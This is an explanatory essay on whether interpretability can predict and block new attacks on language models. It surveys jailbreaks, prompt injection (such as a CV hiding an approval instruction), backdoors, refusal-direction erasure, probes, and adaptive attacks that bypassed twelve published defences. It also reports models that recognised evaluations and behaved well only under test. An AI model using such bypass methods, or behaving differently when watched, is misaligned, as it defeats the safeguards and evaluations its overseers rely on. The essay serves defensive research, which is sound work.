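# Can a mechanistic understanding of past attacks on AI models predict and prevent new kinds of attack?

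## The attacks, the explanations, and what counts as prediction

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, then trains it again to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. Users began finding ways around the refusals as soon as chatbots reached the public. Researchers have since explained many of these attacks by either a pattern inside the model or a gap in its training. An explanation written after an attack is made to fit that attack, so the fit is not evidence that it will apply to new ones. Whether the explanations can help predict new attacks depends on what counts as an explanation and how strictly we define "predict".

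### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a bookshop might train its assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name, but names the murderer when another customer asks it to play a gossiping butler who has read the book. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack similarly, as submitting a modified version, P′, of a request P that the model would refuse, in order to draw an on-topic answer to P.

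In a prompt injection, the model obeys text from a less trusted source, such as a web page, as if it came from a more trusted one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiters who ask a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and it does. A database program can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such partition, because it receives both as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one).

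A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In an image-recognition example from the US standards institute NIST (2025), an attacker tampers with the training so that the model gives any picture containing a square of white pixels a label the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or a phrase. Backdoors can survive later safety training, and a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally.

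An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same general way. Two rewordings of the butler trick belong to one class, while putting the question in a cipher would belong to another. The boundaries between classes are a matter of judgement, and researchers have not agreed on them. In older work on image recognition, the attacker could usually change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, which limited the set of possible attacks. Attacks on text have no comparable limit, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has no clear universal standard for calling an input "novel". Anyone who claims to have forecast a new class therefore has to explain why it counts as new.

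### Looking inside a model

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. One can treat each list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space along which some property, such as harmfulness, varies.

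The simplest way to find a direction is subtraction. Researchers feed the model a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, average the activations for each batch, and take the difference, r. With r scaled to length one, they can strengthen the property in an activation x by adding some of the arrow:

x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. Or they can erase it, by subtracting whatever part of x lies along the arrow:

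x′ = x − (x·r)r

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing one direction from the models' activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The paper concluded that this "refusal direction" was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation, which makes it attractive as a practical defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 performed almost as well as a filter built from a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The test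 used about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

But a probe only shows that the information is there, and that information may play no role in the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of causal guarantees as probing's main weakness. To test whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the model's behaviour. One family of such tests is activation patching, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and check whether the behaviour carries over too.

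In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used steering to test what causes jailbreaks to succeed. They trained probes on 10,800 attempts by 35 attack methods to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They then shifted the activations of five open models towards what the probes associated with success. The most effective shifts nearly doubled the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim), and shifts in the opposite direction lowered it.

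Researchers disagree about how much such a test shows. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same adding and erasing, but treats the results as a sign that a direction is relevant, without calling it the cause. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that patching results change with the choice of prompts and measure, so they show a contribution under one set-up and never the whole algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering can also suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation. The cautious reading is safer for prediction, because an intervention that switches off a known attack in one model shows something that attack needed, and the next attack may need something else.

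### Internal and training-level explanations

Internal explanations use directions and probes to trace an attack to some computation in the model. Training-level explanations cover only what training did and didn't teach the model, and they don't require examining its internals.

Wei and colleagues supplied the best-known example, working only through a chat interface. They proposed that attacks exploit two failures. In the first, competing objectives, training has rewarded the model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and the attacker writes a prompt that makes the two conflict. In the second, mismatched generalization, general training gave the model an ability that the much narrower safety training never covered. For example, a model may be able to read a cipher but not have been trained to refuse harmful requests written in one.

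They then used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 from the developers' own red teaming. They also tested their causal explanation by editing prompts, whereas a study of the model's internals would edit activations. When they replaced the wording that their explanation treated as essential with neutral wording, the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.

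The training-level and internal explanations can both be true of the same attack, but they lead forecasters to look for different things. A training-level theorist looks for skills that the model has but its safety training didn't cover. An internal theorist needs access to the weights and looks for any input that would move the activations away from refusal, however odd or ordinary it reads as text. The distinction matters because many reported predictions are training-level. For instance, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalization and hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time will succeed in combination, which didn't require examining the model's internals.

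Training-level explanations offer this ease, but they are vague. NIST now uses the two failures to categorize jailbreaks that people write by hand, from role-play to translation into rare languages. This is evidence that the two failures are useful for classifying attacks, but weaker evidence that they can predict them, because categories that broad would have fit almost any attack.

### Four achievements and their tests

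People use "predicting attacks" for at least four achievements, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest task is to explain a known attack. The explanation needs to be specific only about that attack, and because it comes afterwards, its timing can't show whether it is right. Researchers can test it by changing the proposed cause, in the activations or in the prompt. If the explanation is right, the attack should then fail.

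Detecting an unseen example of a known class is harder. The test is how well a detector performs on prompts that the developer kept out of its training, and how often it raises false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything catches every attack. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested a defence on 100 jailbreaks and 100 ordinary prompts that were new to it. The jailbreaks came from the same public collection as those in the training data, and the paper left other families of attack to future work. A good score on such a test shows that a defence can handle new prompts, but is only weak evidence that it can handle new classes of attack.

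A forecast of a new class of attack counts as a prediction only if it was written down before the first known attack of that class and was narrow enough to be wrong. A forecast that names the weakness, the kind of input and the models that should fail can be tested. "Models will fail on inputs unlike their safety training" is too broad because, although true, it rules out almost nothing.

Some cases fall awkwardly in between because researchers derive an attack from a theory and then build it themselves. Wei and colleagues did this, so the forecast and its confirmation appeared in the same paper. That should count as some evidence of prediction, but the evidence would be stronger if the theory had owed nothing to existing attacks. They note that jailbreaks users were sharing at the time already exploited competing objectives.

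Preventing a class of attack before anyone uses it is the hardest of the four to do and to prove. The defence must be in place before the first attack, and the attack must then fail for the reason the explanation gave. Attackers who fail seldom publish, so a defence that worked perfectly would leave little record. Researchers therefore simulate the situation by leaving a whole class of attacks out of the data they use to build a defence, then testing the defence against that class. These held-out attacks can stand in for future ones, though imperfectly, because the experimenter already knows what they are.

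All of this assumes that people can agree on whether an attack has worked, and often they cannot. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automatic judges and warns that one may accept a response as a successful attack when another rejects it. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence contains the same judge that the experimenters use to score it and so would be guaranteed a perfect score.

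### Why familiar attacks flatter a detector

Suppose a developer has examples of four jailbreak methods and tests a detector in two ways. In the ordinary test, the developer trains the detector on all four methods and scores it on new prompts from the same four. In the held-out test, the developer trains it on three methods and scores it only on the fourth, repeating this until each method has been held out once. The numbers in the table are invented.

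| Jailbreak method (invented data) | Caught, with the method in training | Caught, with the method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 98% | 90% |
| Storytelling | 97% | 91% |
| Moral persuasion | 96% | 55% |
| Encoded text | 99% | 12% |
| Average | 97.5% | 62% |

The good results in the middle column can mislead, because encoded text is easy to spot by its odd characters, and a detector trained on such prompts will learn to flag those characters, which have nothing to do with harm. The other three methods use plain English, so a detector trained only on those doesn't learn to react to a cipher and catches 12% of encoded prompts. Detection of role-play or storytelling barely drops when that method is left out of training, because the two are similar and training on one teaches the detector most of what it needs to catch the other. Counting them as one method and leaving both out would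 probably give a much lower figure, so the result depends partly on how the experimenter divides attacks into classes.

Experiments have had mixed results. Kirch and colleagues left each of their ten most successful attack methods out of their probes' training, one at a time. On familiar methods, the probes had been right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. On the method left out, mean accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety training.

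Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got much better results. Their classifier uses only the text of the prompt, and it caught between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks of a type left out of training. This is a counterexample to the idea that detectors' performance always collapses on new types of jailbreak, but several things made the task easier. The classifier only had to recognise a jailbreak, while the probes in the other study had to predict whether one would succeed. Three of the five types came from one parent group, so when one of them was left out, the other two stayed in training. The classifier scored lowest on ethical appeals, the most distinct type. The team had also used a model to sort unlabelled prompts into types, with accuracy a little above 80%, so some prompts of the left-out type may have stayed in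 training under another label.

Even when training and test attacks are cleanly separated by method, a probe can still rely on other shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that scored above 98% on familiar data, but the same approach recognised only 0% to 43% of harmful requests in two unseen collections. The team then had a language model rewrite harmful requests as innocent ones with the same grammar, for example by replacing a question about a bomb with one about baking bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests because they had learned phrasing.

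*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the same problem across 18 datasets by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector has plenty of opportunity to learn the source instead of the attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the released prompts for one jailbreak family shared a single underlying request. Testing detectors fairly on that family required building a set of 850 different requests.

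None of these tests includes an adaptive attacker, one who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Fomin says explicitly that a detector could pass the dataset test and still fail against such an attacker. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe in the middle layers of a model blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

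## The case for defending by explanation

A developer who trains a model to refuse each new jailbreak only after someone has used it will always be behind the attackers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes, could change this. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that developers can put filters on a model, but people can trick it in a huge number of ways, and the only way to discover a jailbreak is "to find it empirically". If researchers could look inside the model, he wrote, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks".

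The essay gives jailbreaks only a few sentences and doesn't explain how the blocking would work. Other researchers have supplied most of the missing steps in the argument, which runs as follows. The many attacks invented so far exploit only a few weaknesses, which researchers can identify. When a developer repairs one of these weaknesses, every attack that depends on it fails, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Training a model on known attacks doesn't provide this protection.

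All four steps are claims that experiments can support or refute, but experiments can't determine how finely to distinguish one weakness from another, or how reliable a defence has to be before a developer depends on it.

### Are the weaknesses few?

Jailbreaks look very different from one another. Some are strings of gibberish found by a search program through trial and error, some are requests that a second model rewrote until they got through, and some are scripts written by hand. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, examined four such methods and reported that all of them worked by suppressing the refusal direction in three open models. If that holds widely, defenders have one thing to protect, and a new method will probably have to suppress the same direction.

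Prompt injection seems to need a separate explanation, since the injected text often asks for something harmless in itself, such as approving a CV, which the model has no reason to refuse. One candidate is role confusion, in which a model mistakes who wrote a piece of text. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to it in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026). So a single mechanism can't explain all the attacks.

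The number of weaknesses also depends on how broadly researchers describe them. Wei and colleagues proposed only two training failures, but a developer who learns that the safety training was too narrow still doesn't know what to change. The premise that the weaknesses are few is useful only if it holds when researchers describe them specifically enough to repair.

### Can researchers identify them?

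Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and a developer facing an unknown attack doesn't know that.

In a more natural case from 2026, described in the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, researchers used a tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One part of the tool describes a model's activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from those words alone, so the description has to carry real information. The tool traced the model's odd habit of answering in Russian to malformed training data. It also found signs in 10 of 16 evaluations that the model recognised it was being tested, and in 7 of those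 10 the model had never said so.

The Russian answers were visible before anyone looked inside the model, so explaining them was diagnosis. The unspoken awareness of being tested is closer to what a forecaster needs, because the model's words didn't reveal it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, goes further and proposes studying a model's internals on ordinary inputs to predict which other inputs will cause trouble. If this worked for attacks, a defender could prepare for a new kind before anyone used it.

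Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-author Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability can ever explain a large model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a model to the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. An explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection for jailbreak defense because a jailbreak is more or less an edge case, a request phrased in a way that the usual rule doesn't cover.

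They also think the record is poor. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they tried another collection of text, it responded to different kinds altogether. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei himself thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

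Eric Ho of Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in the answer, replies in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems by studying them at several levels. He says interpretability researchers have it easier because they can read every number in a model and run as many experiments as they can afford. That is true, but being able to read every number doesn't make the explanation any shorter.

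Leo Gao of OpenAI discusses the length of explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models they train from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

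A better reply is that Hendrycks and Hiscott object only to working from the bottom up. They favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and they list resistance to attacks among the things this approach has already improved. The refusal direction is one such pattern, so they and the people they criticise may want much the same research on jailbreaks. The edge cases remain a problem, though, because a single direction greatly simplifies a model and attackers will look for whatever it leaves out.

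A defender does not always need a full explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, despite understanding very little of the model's internals.

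Most outsiders couldn't have done this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that the powerful models that motivate much of this research are often proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their internals. Finding these models' weaknesses from the inside is therefore left mostly to the companies that sell them.

### Does repairing a weakness block new attacks?

The case leans hardest on this step, and Yu and colleagues tried to carry it out. They train a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the signal it normally relies on to recognise them. For each batch of training, they recompute the refusal direction r and erase it from the activations x of every harmful request, but add back a term m:

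x′ = x − (x·r)r + m

where m is the average component along r for harmless requests. Measured along r, the harmful request now looks harmless, much as it would after a successful jailbreak. The training still rewards the model only for refusing, so the model has to learn other signs of harm. Conventional training against attacks can take thousands of runs of the model to produce a single example, whereas this method imitates the effect of an attack without having to find one. Afterwards, all three models resisted a wide range of attack methods better than before. These were methods that other people had already invented, so the result supports the premise without quite testing it.

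Anthropic described a related repair in *Assistant Axis* in January 2026. Researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. The direction that accounted for most of the variation ran from characters like the ordinary helpful assistant to characters quite unlike it. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, like the customer's request for a gossiping butler, so the researchers capped the activations along this direction to keep them within their normal range. In tests built on 1,100 jailbreak attempts, capping cut harmful responses by roughly half without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

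The cap also helped when nobody was attacking the model. In one simulated conversation, a model drifted into encouraging a user's delusions, but with the cap on, it answered the same messages with suitable caution. If the argument is right, repairs should help in cases like this as well as against attacks. But the cap prevented only about half of the harmful responses to jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks were all of the role-playing kind it was meant for.

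Finding the relevant information inside a model doesn't mean anyone can use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four interpretability methods for correcting a model's errors in a safety-critical task, and none of them worked, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. Refusal may be easier to repair, because earlier experiments showed that adding or erasing one direction changes it. Still, anyone who proposes a repair has to show that it works, even if they understand the weakness well.

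Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues more generally in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour will give highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. He used to believe that interpretability would. He now thinks that the errors in its tools are too fundamental, and that nobody should expect to be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

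Nanda was writing about AI that deceives its makers, but the point also applies to blocking "all" jailbreaks. To do that, a developer would have to know that no weakness was left, and a search that finds nothing may have missed one. A commenter on Gao's essay made a similar objection, that to be certain of any answer about a model, one would have to show that no hidden structure in it makes the answer wrong.

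Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences, since it makes different mistakes from the others and may catch what they miss. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as really simple and boring but effective.

In this version of the case, defenders can't stop all attacks but still get most of what they want. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and its developer repairs six. Attackers can still exploit the other four, but six whole classes of attack no longer work, including any variations that people would have invented later. Amodei's goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, is closer to this version than to his remark about jailbreaks.

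In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei says interpretability should work like a hidden exam, separate from training. If developers train a model on what they see inside it, interpretability is no longer an independent check, so he advises them to be "very hesitant" to do this with models they intend to release. But the repair proposed by Yu and colleagues builds training around an internal signal. It may make a model sturdier but also make the refusal direction a worse guide to what the model is doing. In another footnote, Amodei limits the whole case to models that people reach through a company's servers, because anyone who can download the weights can remove the safeguards.

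### Why not just patch the known attacks?

Gao compares fixing a model without understanding it to repairing broken software by switching settings at random until it runs. The fix may last, but nobody can say when it will stop working. Someone who knows why a fix works can better predict which changes would break it, and may get some warning before it fails. The role confusion researchers, whom Schneier quotes, likewise expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly.

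Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, replied in the comments that perceiving roles properly wouldn't end the attacks either. People are much better than models at knowing who is talking to them, he argued, and fraudsters still fool them all the time. That seems right, but a model as hard to fool as a careful bank clerk would still be a large improvement.

Patches can generalise. The classifier that Hawkins and colleagues built from examples alone worked well on unfamiliar types of jailbreak. But the case for explanation only requires that a defence built on an understanding of the model generalises further than one built on examples alone.

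Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many concepts, only a few of which are active at once. They predicted that a classifier built from these readable concepts would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. This was only one tool, and Gao's supporters could fairly say that labelling a concept is a long way from understanding a mechanism. Still, anyone who believed the argument would naturally have made the same prediction, and the researchers who reported its failure had spent much of a year hoping the tool would succeed.

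## The case for relying on red teaming

Most of the explanations described so far, including those of Wei and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, began with attacks that people had already found. Supporters of red teaming see this as normal. In their view, people find attacks by trying to break models, and only later, if ever, work out why the attacks succeed.

On this view, a developer can defend a model without understanding the mechanisms behind attacks. It is usually easier to tell whether an attack worked than why it worked, especially with agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a browser. If someone hides an instruction in a web page and the agent then sends that person a password, the attack succeeded. The developer can therefore search for attacks, patch the model against those that work, and repeat. This is a good strategy only if the search finds weaknesses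 that the defenders missed and the patches also stop attacks other than the ones that prompted them.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have their own models to defend.

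Three of the defences add instructions or markings to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate model as a filter to screen text for signs of an attack. The other two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden test that the model should pass unless someone has tampered with its input.

For each defence, the team picked the attacker that seemed most likely to beat it. One attacker is a program that uses the target model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Another is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its attacks make progress. A third searches for attacks by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The team also recruited more than 500 people through an online competition with a first prize of $8,000.

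The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
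| Filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every test |

The tests and models varied from one defence to another, so the table doesn't rank the defences. It does show how little the older tests had revealed. For example, only 2% of attacks from a standard collection had succeeded against MetaSecAlign. Circuit Breakers, which changes the model's internal representations, did no better than defences that leave the internals unchanged.

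Access to the models' internals didn't help the attackers much either. Nasr and colleagues call the methods that use the weights unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on text instead. Having the weights is not the same as understanding them, so this doesn't refute the case for mechanistic explanation, but it does show that attackers can achieve a lot without one.

People were better attackers than the search program. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each combination, while the program got a single run of up to 800 attempts. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them beat the program, with 75%, and the other two did worse than it.

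The results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini, where the standard attacks never worked and the search program succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. The team expects a bigger budget to raise those figures. They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks against them were bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

A more important limit for prediction is that the team noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks the search program found, though they only glanced at them. The study therefore shows how readily attackers can adapt old ideas to a new defence, but it is much weaker evidence that searching finds new classes of attack.

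Nasr and colleagues conclude that researchers have been testing language models as if they were image classifiers, where a simple program can find most weaknesses. They think testing language models is closer to computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks reveals little, because real attackers won't keep to the list. The inventors of a defence should try as hard as they can to break it, assuming an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They should also make it easy for other people to try to break it.

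### Learning from failed attempts

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues found much the same thing in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences for agents on 100 cases, using attacks adapted to each defence, and got past every one more than half the time. Ordinary injections had worked only 9% of the time on one undefended agent, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. So an attacker who had studied the defence did far better against that agent than an ordinary attacker facing no defence. A filter trained to recognise injections caught 61% of the ordinary ones but no more than 10% of the adaptive ones.

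Those were small models, and the attacker had full access to both the agent and the defence, which outsiders attacking a commercial product don't have. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used stronger models and an attacker that saw only the defender's responses and whether each attempt had worked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 simulated tasks.

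On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini and never against Claude or GPT-5.4. With up to 15 attempts, the rates rose to 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising when the experiment stopped. The defender started afresh on each attempt, while the attacker kept a record of its earlier attempts and the defender's responses.

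That record mattered more than the number of attempts. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without it failed in all 36, though both had 15 attempts. An attacker that reads a refusal and changes its approach is arguably forming a small theory of the defender, limited to one model and one task. It works this theory out during the attack, without needing anyone to explain the model beforehand.

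Jain and colleagues also tried a one-paragraph patch that told the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. On the two tasks where attackers relied on invented authority, no attacks succeeded with the patch. On a task that required the defender to keep a password secret, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after. An overall success rate would not show this difference, so red teams need to record which attacks a patch stops as well as how many.

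### Turning attacks into training data

Patching attacks one at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to use each discovered attack to block similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers focus on blocking new jailbreaks quickly instead of seeking a perfect defence. The developer watches for new jailbreaks and, when one appears, has a language model write many variations on it, applied to other harmful requests. The developer then trains a filter on these variations together with ordinary messages.

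The test covered six jailbreak strategies. After one example of each, the best version of the method cut their success rate by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the developer had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from training on variations of each strategy written by a model. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without these variations, compared with 1.3% when the model made 1,000 attempts at writing them for each strategy. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

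These numbers are impressive for a defence that needs so little information, but the unseen variants all used strategies already included in the filter's training. For example, one variant put the request in a different code from the one in training. The experiment therefore tested whether the filter could detect new examples of a known strategy. The method can't be applied to a new strategy until somebody has used it and the developer has noticed.

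Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, tried to produce new attacks in the laboratory instead. GPT-4o extracted strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks, and a second model, the Meta-Attacker, used them against a Defender, initially a model with Circuit Breakers. The Meta-Attacker analysed its failures, proposed new strategies and trained on its successes. The researchers then trained the Defender to refuse the attacks that had worked, and repeated the process.

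In the first round, the Meta-Attacker's success rate rose from 55% to 73%, and the Defender's training cut it to 4%. In the second round, the rate rose to 9%, and more training brought it down to 7%. The Meta-Attacker still succeeded 60% of the time against another protected model that had taken no part in the contest, so it hadn't simply become weaker.

The team also tested the Defender on five attacks that the ten papers didn't cover. Four of these had barely worked even before the contest, so they showed little. The fifth succeeded every time before the contest, 96% of the time after the first round, and 38% after the second. That is real progress against an attack from outside the training data, but a 38% success rate is still useful to an attacker.

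The contest also produced something close to a forecast. In the second round, the Meta-Attacker generated a strategy very similar to a published type of attack that wasn't in the ten papers, in which a request is spread over several messages. The Meta-Attacker's original training data may have described such attacks, which weakens the evidence, but the result still suggests that a search can sometimes find a class of attack that the experimenters left out.

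### Automated attackers at the leading companies

The leading AI companies now run this cycle on their own products. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described a system that constantly attacks Gemini. The company had built it partly because searching for weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient. According to SecurityWeek, the company then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks the system had found. Adaptive attacks had raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

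OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a fuller account. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages and click on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model can try out a draft attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and the private reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The company reported strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and a new class of attacks that led it to retrain the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it.

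If the class was new, OpenAI came close to preventing it by searching for attacks. This is probably the best single example for the red teamers' case. But the company didn't define the class precisely enough for outsiders to judge whether it was new, and it published no success rates from before and after the patch.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more ambitious attacker trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against an opponent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that existing red-teaming methods couldn't keep up with the models, and that the usual robustness tests had already become too easy for the newest ones. The company used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that the company has kept GPT-Red private because it works too well to release.

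People still supply some of the attacks, though some researchers now have AI agents invent attack algorithms. In June 2026, Anthropic reported testing for prompt injection with a combination of outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

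*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates one they already have, and sort it by technique and effect. Software then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain and test its defences.

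The check for duplicates is important. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more prompt injections had left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Peng and colleagues had found that more variations helped, so the effect of extra data probably depends on what the data contains. A red team needs at least a rough idea of what makes two attacks work to decide whether they are the same, so some explanation is useful even to people who rely on searching.

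### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to relying on red teaming is that testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. Nasr and colleagues accept this, writing that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Companies word their results accordingly. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" in Claude Fable 5.1, a result that depends on the search as much as on the model.

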